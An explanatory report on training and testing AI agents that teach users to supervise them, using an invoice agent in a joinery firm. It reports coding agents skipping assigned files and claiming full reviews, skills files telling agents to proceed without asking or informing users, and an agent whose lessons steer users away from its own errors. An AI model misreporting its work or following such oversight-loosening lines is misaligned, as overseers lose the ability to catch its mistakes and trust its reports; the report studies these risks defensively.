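The easiest method is to add instructions without changing the model. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Code an explanatory style, which adds notes on why Claude chose an approach, and a learning style, in which Claude leaves small pieces of code for the user to write. Both mainly teach programming. That helps with supervision, since programmers who know more catch more defects, but neither style systematically teaches how Claude fails. Users also have to switch the styles on, and those who do are probably not the ones who approve everything without reading it.

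A developer could write a similar mode for invoices in an afternoon, telling the agent to ask for the manager's view before giving its own. Judging when to ask is harder. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes tests of whether a model encourages learning, but each test pairs a question, for example about a statistical method, with a request for guidance that doesn't give the answer. A model scores well if it follows that request and offers useful background and support. The joinery manager has made no such request, so her agent would have to decide whether this Friday is a good time for a lesson.

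### Examples of good teaching

In supervised training, a model learns to imitate examples. Experienced bookkeepers could write several hundred examples, each showing an invoice, what the user already knows and what a good teacher would do next. Many should show the agent paying the bill and saying nothing, because a model trained only on lessons would probably learn to give one every time.

The examples might also teach more than the developer intended. Askell and colleagues report that training Claude in even narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how it understands itself. They worry that if Claude learned always to recommend professional help, even when this didn't serve the person, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person's needs. Similarly, examples in which the agent asks the manager to check every payment could teach it to shift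 blame to her. Examples that give the reason for each question might reduce this risk.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce one kind of example automatically. The method, Empower, is meant to train a coding assistant to stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. It takes programs that people have already written and uses a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation is. It then picks the longest stretch whose overall probability stays above a threshold and trains the assistant to write only that much. If each step is 90% predictable and the threshold is 50%, the assistant writes six steps and stops, because the probability of seven in a row is 48%.

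The theory behind it defines empowerment as the influence a person's actions have on what happens later. A programmer has little influence while typing predictable code, so the assistant takes over that part and leaves the decisions to her. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time, accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and deleted 26% less of what they had accepted. Training the assistant this way also raised a simulated programmer's success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% compared with ordinary supervised training.

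These results concern what people can do with the assistant's help, while S is about what they can do without it. Predictability is also a poor guide to where a supervisor should look. When an invoice matches an order, the most predictable step is to pay it, so an agent trained this way would probably pay the second timber bill without stopping. It would stop when the struggling supplier asks for early payment, but the manager would have noticed that choice anyway.

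### A separate policy that decides when to teach

A developer could instead leave the agent unchanged and train a small policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, to decide what help the user gets. Buçinca and colleagues built one for people choosing which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. The policy chose whether an AI adviser, which was wrong in just over a quarter of cases, would stay silent, give a reason without a recommendation, give both, or offer both on request.

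The researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help. From those records they calculated which kind worked best in each of 64 situations, which differed in the topic, the person's knowledge, the person's need for cognition and whether the AI was right. This is offline reinforcement learning, because they trained the policy on stored records without experimenting on people during training. The reward was a weighted sum of the person's accuracy on the current question and on later questions without AI, much like *J* without the term for time. Because the effect on later accuracy is delayed, the researchers credited each kind of help with the person's later unaided answers on the same topic.

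Policies trained for immediate accuracy worked well. In the first experiment, with 316 people, those with a high need for cognition answered 75% of questions correctly with such a policy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone. Learning was much harder to improve. People with a low need for cognition did better on later questions with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy, but no better than people who always got a recommendation and a reason. In the second experiment, with 964 people, the learning policy produced no significant gain for anyone. Buçinca and colleagues think this was partly because they had cut the number of practice questions from 21 to 15 to make room for more test questions.

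The second experiment also included a group who always got a reason without a recommendation. Among people with a low need for cognition, this group learned more about exercise than people who got both a reason and a recommendation, but they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. A joinery manager could likewise get better at invoices and worse at supervising the agent that handles them. A developer would therefore have to measure S using the agent's own errors rather than a general bookkeeping quiz.

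The accuracy policies mostly worked by withholding help when the AI was wrong. They could do this because the researchers had supplied information that identified those cases, which no real agent has. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic. If the joinery agent knew which bills it had matched wrongly, it could correct them, and the manager would have no errors to catch.

Still, a separate policy has practical advantages for teaching. Auditors can read a table of 64 situations far more easily than they can inspect a language model. A developer could also collect the training records safely by randomly varying the lessons among users who agree to it and testing them in the practice queue. But help on request, one of the four kinds of help, may not suit the people who most need teaching. When it was available, people with a low need for cognition asked for it 21% of the time, compared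 with 52% for the others.

### Practice with a simulated supervisor

The most ambitious method trains the agent itself by reinforcement learning over many weeks of simulated work, with a simulated person who learns, forgets and gets bored. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) comes close to part of this. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, while a supervisor chooses whether to trust it or look. The supervisor can change the action only if the agent asks and the supervisor looks. Both lose points for unsafe actions and each time the agent asks or the supervisor looks.

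In the first experiment, an agent learned an efficient route through a simple grid, and the researchers then put lava across the route. During training, safety violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the share of steps on which the agent asked or the supervisor looked fell from about half to 28%. The main test used 144 scenarios in which an assistant has tools and an incomplete instruction, such as a request to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or how much. One copy of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the agent and another played the supervisor. After training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones, and the supervisor looked in 99.8% and 2.7%, respectively.

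So reinforcement learning can teach an agent to be selective about asking, at least when each scenario clearly separates risky steps from safe ones. But the "human" in these results is the second language model, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with people to future work. Their supervisor learns when to look but doesn't need to learn how, because the outcome is safe whenever the agent asks and the supervisor looks. An agent trained with a supervisor who never misses anything gains nothing from teaching. Anthropic's paid testers, by contrast, looked at a dangerous command and refused it 13.6% of the time.

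Overman and Bayati also prove that when the agent benefits from acting alone more often, the human can't lose, provided that the two players' incentives move together and asking is a burden for the agent. They treat these conditions as specifications for a designer to meet. A designer can set the agent's rewards, but not the incentives of a user such as an office manager who wants to leave work on time.

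To train an agent for S, a developer would need to give the simulated manager a separate chance of catching each kind of error. Feedback would raise that chance, while time and routine prompts would lower it. Nobody knows how fast it should fall, since the experiments on teaching people to supervise ended within a session. If the manager's skill halves in ten days, the agent should practise with her weekly, but if her skill halves in ten weeks, the agent could wait much longer. A developer could train with a range of plausible rates and then correct the agent with records from real users. The developer would still have to wait until week ten for those records, but the agent would give fewer bad lessons in the meantime.

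### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Companies already write down how their models should behave, and Anthropic uses its constitution for Claude directly in training. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous and not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants. They also want it to point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one it was given, though not necessarily to fix them. An invoice agent that followed this advice would mention a suspicious second bill if it noticed one.

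Claude's constitution tells Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, but whether Claude should teach still depends largely on what the user wants. The constitution also gives high priority to human oversight of AI, but defines this as not undermining people's ability to correct AI. An agent can meet that standard while its user loses the skills needed to check its work, such as how to read an invoice.

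OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, whose October 2025 version told models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. That advice favours an agent that keeps working over one that stops to ask what the manager would check.

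On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and OpenAI has added a default on doing so. Lessons in supervision would fit that description well, but the value doesn't clearly require them, because a model could also support the manager's agency by summarising Friday's payments clearly and letting her choose.

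The change may not affect behaviour much for now. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. Deciding when to interrupt a busy user with a lesson is one such case. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

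### Files that tell the agent not to ask

Even an agent trained to teach supervision may not do so, because others can instruct it not to. Askell and colleagues say that operators, the companies that build products on Claude, can restrict its default behaviour if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason. For example, an accounting software company could tell Claude not to give lessons because customers find them annoying.

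An agent may also follow instructions written by strangers, because people freely copy skills from one another. A skill is a reusable package of instructions that an agent loads when a task matches the skill's description. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) analysed 1.53 million English-language skills from GitHub and found that 5.8% contained at least one line that loosens human oversight, for example by telling the agent to proceed without asking or to keep going until it has finished. About 70% of these lines applied unconditionally. Lines that tighten oversight were more common, appearing in 16.9% of skills.

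The software that identified these lines makes mistakes, and the search probably missed many that were worded differently, so the true share is likely to be higher. Sanko and Tian regard most of the lines as conveniences rather than attacks. Typical lines answer "yes" in advance to an installation program's questions or let a series of tests run uninterrupted. Skills that run commands or install packages were more likely to contain such lines, even after the researchers adjusted for how much text about oversight each skill contained. Among the most widely copied lines, the most common kind told the agent to act without informing the user, which would remove the agent's explanations as well as its questions.

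The study measured what the files contain and did not test whether agents obey them. But if the joinery agent loaded a skill with an instruction to pay all matched invoices without asking, it might skip both the confirmation and the question about the delivery note. Sanko and Tian distinguish checkpoints that software enforces from those that exist only as instructions, and a skill can remove the second kind. A developer should therefore put the hold on large payments in separate software. The lessons are harder to protect this way because they depend on the agent's judgement, although software could still schedule the practice queue.

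Authors could limit the damage by stating where a line applies, such as only in automated tests. Much of the problem also comes from a few popular sources, and 1.1% of the distinct wordings make up half of all occurrences. Existing security scanners help little because they look for malicious code. The better of the two scanners the researchers tested caught 46% of the lines that loosen oversight, and nearly three-quarters of its warnings were wrong. When the researchers instead asked the scanner's underlying language model about oversight, it caught 61%, and 29% of its warnings were wrong. A developer could run this kind of check before an agent loads a new skill and show the user any line that would stop the agent from asking or explaining.

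## How to test whether the teaching works

After ten weeks with an agent that teaches, users might approve payments quickly, say they feel confident and give the lessons five stars. These results wouldn't show whether the users can catch mistakes, because an office manager could do all three and still pay the timber merchant twice.

### What approvals, confidence and ratings miss

Approvals don't distinguish a good supervisor from an inattentive one, because nearly everything a decent agent proposes is fine. Confidence is not much better, since people in *Looks Fine to Me* felt about as sure when they missed a silent defect as when they caught it. The study's measures of gaze and heart rate did not reliably distinguish those cases either. Time was more informative, with people spending an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. But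 time is still a poor test, because fixing a defect takes time once someone has found it, and a manager can leave an invoice on the screen without reading it.

Users may even give better ratings to a screen that leads them to supervise less well. When Hossain and colleagues compared approval screens, reviewers gave the plain prompt a workload score of 27 and the ledger, which displays consequences, a score of 43. A company that chose the screen its users found easier would choose the plain prompt, even though reviewers approved more than twice as many harmful requests with it.

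### Two rates and one number

A proper test needs proposals that the tester knows to be harmful or harmless. The tester measures the share of harmful proposals that the user approves (the unsafe approval rate) and the share of harmless ones that the user approves (the legitimate approval rate). The test needs both rates because a user who refused everything would score a perfect 0% on unsafe approvals.

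The two rates are awkward to compare when both move. With the ledger, unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 24.2%, but legitimate approvals also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%. Perhaps the reviewers had merely become warier of everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to raise the alarm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a task of this kind, and Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the theory to people who check AI-assisted work. Its measure of sensitivity, written *d′*, is

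*d′ = z(share of harmful proposals refused) − z(share of harmless proposals refused)*

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who refuses harmful and harmless proposals equally often has a sensitivity of zero, however strict she is.

With the plain prompt, reviewers refused 45.0% of harmful requests and 8.3% of harmless ones. The *z* values are −0.126 and −1.383, which gives a sensitivity of 1.26. With the ledger, they refused 75.8% and 14.2%, which gives *z* values of 0.701 and −1.073 and a sensitivity of 1.77. The plain log of events falls in between, at 1.60. Reviewers with the ledger became somewhat stricter, but they also got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If they had only become stricter, refusing 75.8% of harmful requests would have reduced their approvals of harmless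 ones to about 71%, but they approved 86%.

The estimate is rough. Even if every decision counted as independent, the gain in sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to about 1.06.

Measuring accuracy alone would miss such differences. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes two hypothetical forensic analysts who use different AI systems and get identical results, although the systems have led them to decide in different ways. One may now need far more evidence than the other before objecting. If two managers in the joinery office differed like this, the more lenient one would do well in a year with little fraud but badly in a month when a fraudster targeted the firm.

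When harmful proposals are rare, a strict manager refuses many good ones for each harmful one she stops. At the ledger's rates, if ten of 1,000 proposals were harmful, she would stop seven or eight of them and refuse about 140 good ones. She would probably grow more lenient rather than keep refusing so many good proposals. Airport screeners similarly miss more weapons when weapons are rare, because they become more willing to pass a bag.

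### Planted errors and airport X-rays

Real errors make a poor test because they are rare, and if the user misses one, perhaps nobody will ever discover it. Seeded errors, which the tester plants, solve both problems. Airports have used them for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce Threat Image Projection, which shows screeners fictional guns and other threats at random during their shifts and records how they respond. The software adds a stored picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners then learn whether they spotted it, which they could seldom do with real weapons.

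Fake test cases have to look real. *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (2018) notes that projecting fake threats raises screeners' attention and motivation, but that screeners should not be able to spot a fake by the visual flaws the software leaves. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, Monichetti and Snyder (2000) planned to compare screeners' hits, misses and false alarms on real and fictional threats. Someone testing how well people supervise an invoice agent could make the same comparison between old duplicate invoices that the firm really received and new ones made up for the test. If people catch the made-up ones more easily, the test overstates how well they catch real ones.

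Past failures could supply test items. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Such runs make fair test items because a user who looks in the right place can find that evidence.

The difficulty of the errors matters as much as their realism. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people resolved 8% of silent defects on the hardest task and 75% on the easiest. A manager who happened to get easy errors in week ten would seem to have learned a lot. For judging an individual screener, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling many results, using a large, representative library of threats, and allowing for how hard each image is.

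### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose the agent will stop asking about small invoices once the manager has shown that she catches more than 70% of errors. If she caught exactly 70%, her chance of catching eight in a row would be 5.8%, and nine in a row 4.0%. She therefore needs nine in a row to meet the usual 5% significance level. Peh and colleagues use the same arithmetic to decide how often an AI model must fail a test question before they can trust that it won't pass unaided.

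| To show that she catches more than | Catches in a row needed | Invoices until that many real errors occur, at 1 in 100 | Time at 12 invoices a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 500 | 42 weeks |
| 70% | 9 | 900 | 75 weeks |
| 80% | 14 | 1,400 | 117 weeks |
| 90% | 29 | 2,900 | 242 weeks |

The joinery firm would have to wait almost a year and a half for nine real errors, but if it planted one a week, it would have an answer by week ten. Catching nine in a row is a harsh standard, though, because a manager who catches 90% of errors on average has only a 39% chance of doing it. If the rule allows one miss, she needs to catch 13 out of 14, and her chance of passing rises to 58%.

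These figures cover one kind of error. If skill at spotting duplicates is a poor predictor of skill at spotting forged bank details, as the spacecraft experiments suggest, testing a manager on ten kinds of failure takes 90 planted errors, or almost two years of weekly tests. A small firm therefore can't certify its manager on everything, but a developer with thousands of users can learn which lessons work by giving each user a few tests and pooling the results.

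Frequent testing also affects the vigilance it measures. One planted error a week among a dozen invoices makes errors eight or nine times as common as they would otherwise be, which should keep the manager more alert. That is a benefit if the tests continue permanently, but if they stop in week ten, her extra alertness may stop too, and her score would then overstate how well she catches errors.

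### Consent, safety and surveillance

The manager can agree to the practice of planting errors, knowing that some invoices will be fake but not which ones. Asking her to approve each error in advance would spoil the test. She can decline at home, but her consent means less at work because the person asking for it pays her wages.

The fake invoices must be harmless whatever she does with them. Separate software has to block the payment if she approves one and promptly tell her it was fake if she refuses, or she may ring the timber merchant to complain about a bill it never sent. A labelled practice queue avoids this confusion and suits everyday lessons, but a trial would have to mix the fakes with real invoices, with her agreement, so that she doesn't know when to concentrate.

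Planted errors can reduce trust, as Bainbridge feared, but they can also cause the opposite mistake, which may do more harm. A manager who sees a real email with forged bank details may assume it is another test and handle it carelessly. Airport staff can treat every weapon as real until the screen shows otherwise, and a manager supervising an invoice agent would need an equally firm routine.

Test results are also records of an employee's lapses. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is subject to Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its value once people have a reason to aim at it. A manager whose bonus depended on catching planted errors would learn to recognise the fakes, or would query every invoice. An employer who ranked staff on nine tests would also sometimes discipline people for bad luck, because someone who catches 70% of errors has about a 10% chance of catching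 four or fewer out of nine. The testing software could show individual results only to the manager who took the tests and to the lesson scheduler, delete them after a few months, and give the employer group totals. In a firm with one office manager, a total would reveal that person's results, so the employer should get nothing.

### A trial with four groups

No experiment has yet followed people through several weeks of lessons in supervising an agent and then tested them. A trial that could settle the main disputes would recruit people who are new to agents, assign them at random to four groups, and give them all the same agent for ten weeks:

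- The first group gets ordinary approval prompts and no lessons.
- The second gets lessons from the agent.
- The third gets the same lessons, with the same exercises and timing, from an independent source that the agent can't influence.
- The fourth gets no lessons, and an automated reviewer checks the agent's actions.

The agent in the second group should choose its own words and examples, as it would in a real product. If it followed a fixed script, the trial couldn't detect whether the agent tends to teach users to supervise it too leniently.

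People should take the tests with access to the invoices, orders and bank records, but without being able to ask the agent what it thinks. Otherwise the trial may measure the AI's skill instead of theirs. Peh and colleagues calculate that if someone without the skill can get a question right half the time by repeating an AI's answer, the question gives only a third as much information about a person of average ability, so a test needs three times as many questions.

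Some planted errors should be of kinds that no lesson covered, to test whether users can catch more than the errors they were taught to look for. Some tests should come ten weeks after the last lesson, and others after an update to the agent's model. Peh and colleagues treat any change of model as a new version of the test and would recheck every question, since the new model may make different mistakes.

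For the fourth group, the trial must also count the harm that gets through when everything is switched on and the minutes each user spends, because an automated reviewer could stop most of the harm while its users learn nothing. Teaching adds most if it helps people catch what the reviewer misses. Wang, Wen and colleagues calculate the chance that both checks fail by multiplying the first check's miss rate by the second's miss rate *on the errors the first one missed*. Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer had missed, well below their overall rate, so people tended to miss the same commands as the software. The trial should therefore include planted errors that an automated reviewer has already approved.

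The trial could reasonably aim to detect a rise from 28% to 51% in the share of errors caught, since participants in the coding study improved by that much after feedback. For an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, it needs about 67 people per group, or 268 in all, with one seeded error per person. If a quarter drop out by week ten, it should start with 90 per group.

That is probably optimistic, because the coding participants improved within a single session and some of the gain may wear off by the final test. If half of it did, the trial would need about 260 people per group. Comparing the two kinds of teacher would take about 390 per group if the independent source's students caught 51% of errors and the agent's caught 41%. Giving everyone five planted errors would reduce this to about 140, provided that each person's results on the five were only weakly correlated (0.2).

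If both taught groups still did better than the untaught group after the delay, vigilance would be more teachable than the doubters think. A gap between the two taught groups would support those who want someone other than the agent to do the teaching. If the automated reviewer let through as little harm as either course and took much less of the users' time, most joinery firms should buy the reviewer.

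### Scoring the agent instead of the user

A trial like this takes most of a year, and developers release new models faster than that. Benchmarks, which score a model's replies directly, take hours. *HumanAgencyBench* has 500 tests of whether a model encourages learning. Each reply starts with ten points, and another AI model deducts seven if it gives away the answer, four if it asks no guiding questions, and smaller amounts for faults such as confusing explanations. The 25 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 33.5%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 62.0%. A typical reply explained the method step by step and then stated the answer.

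The benchmark doesn't measure whether anyone learns, because it simulates the user's message and ends the conversation after one reply. It also can't show whether an agent picks a good moment to teach, remembers what the user got wrong last month, or keeps quiet when it should. Its scoring suits coursework better than supervision. An agent that told the manager it recognises duplicates only by invoice number could lose seven points for giving away the answer, even though she needs that fact and has no good way to work it out. The AI judges were also less consistent when scoring this behaviour than others. The benchmark's makers advise against treating its scores as a target and call for randomised trials to find out how such behaviour affects people.

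*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which comes closer to testing supervision. It measures whether a monitor can find important choices that an agent made without showing them to the user, and can point to the evidence. The benchmark scores monitors rather than lessons, but a tester could use a monitor that did well to list the choices an agent hadn't disclosed while handling a month of invoices, then check whether the agent's lessons ever mentioned them.

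### Catching a teacher that hides its own faults

An agent could pass the trial on average even if its users still miss its worst recurring errors. To detect this, an auditor has to break the results down by kind of error. The figures below are invented.

| Share of errors caught | No lessons | Lessons from the agent | Independent lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors common to most agents | 30% | 60% | 60% |
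| Errors typical of this agent | 30% | 20% | 60% |

The second row shows that the course made people worse at catching the agent's own mistakes. The agent's students catch 20% of them, compared with 30% for people who had no lessons. The course still looks like a modest success overall, because if the two kinds of error are equally common, the students catch 40% of all errors and the untaught group catches 30%. If the students had also caught 30% of the agent's own mistakes, the agent would merely have left the topic out. Their lower score suggests that the lessons steered them away from checking for these mistakes, for example by assuring them that known suppliers are safe. Detecting a drop from 30% to 20% takes about 290 people per group, so only a developer or an outside body with access to many offices could do it.

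The auditor can also create the fault. For example, the auditor could alter a test copy of the agent so that it ignores changes to suppliers' bank details. The auditor could then let the copy teach and see whether its students stop checking those changes. The agent must not know which fault is under test, or it may teach that topic well and neglect the rest.

Auditors also shouldn't rely on the agent's own report of what it taught. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving agents impossible tasks, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether they admit they can't do them. To test a teaching agent, the auditor could delete a delivery note before the agent reads it, then ask the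 agent to show the manager how it checked the note. The agent shouldn't be teaching her if it describes a check it never made.
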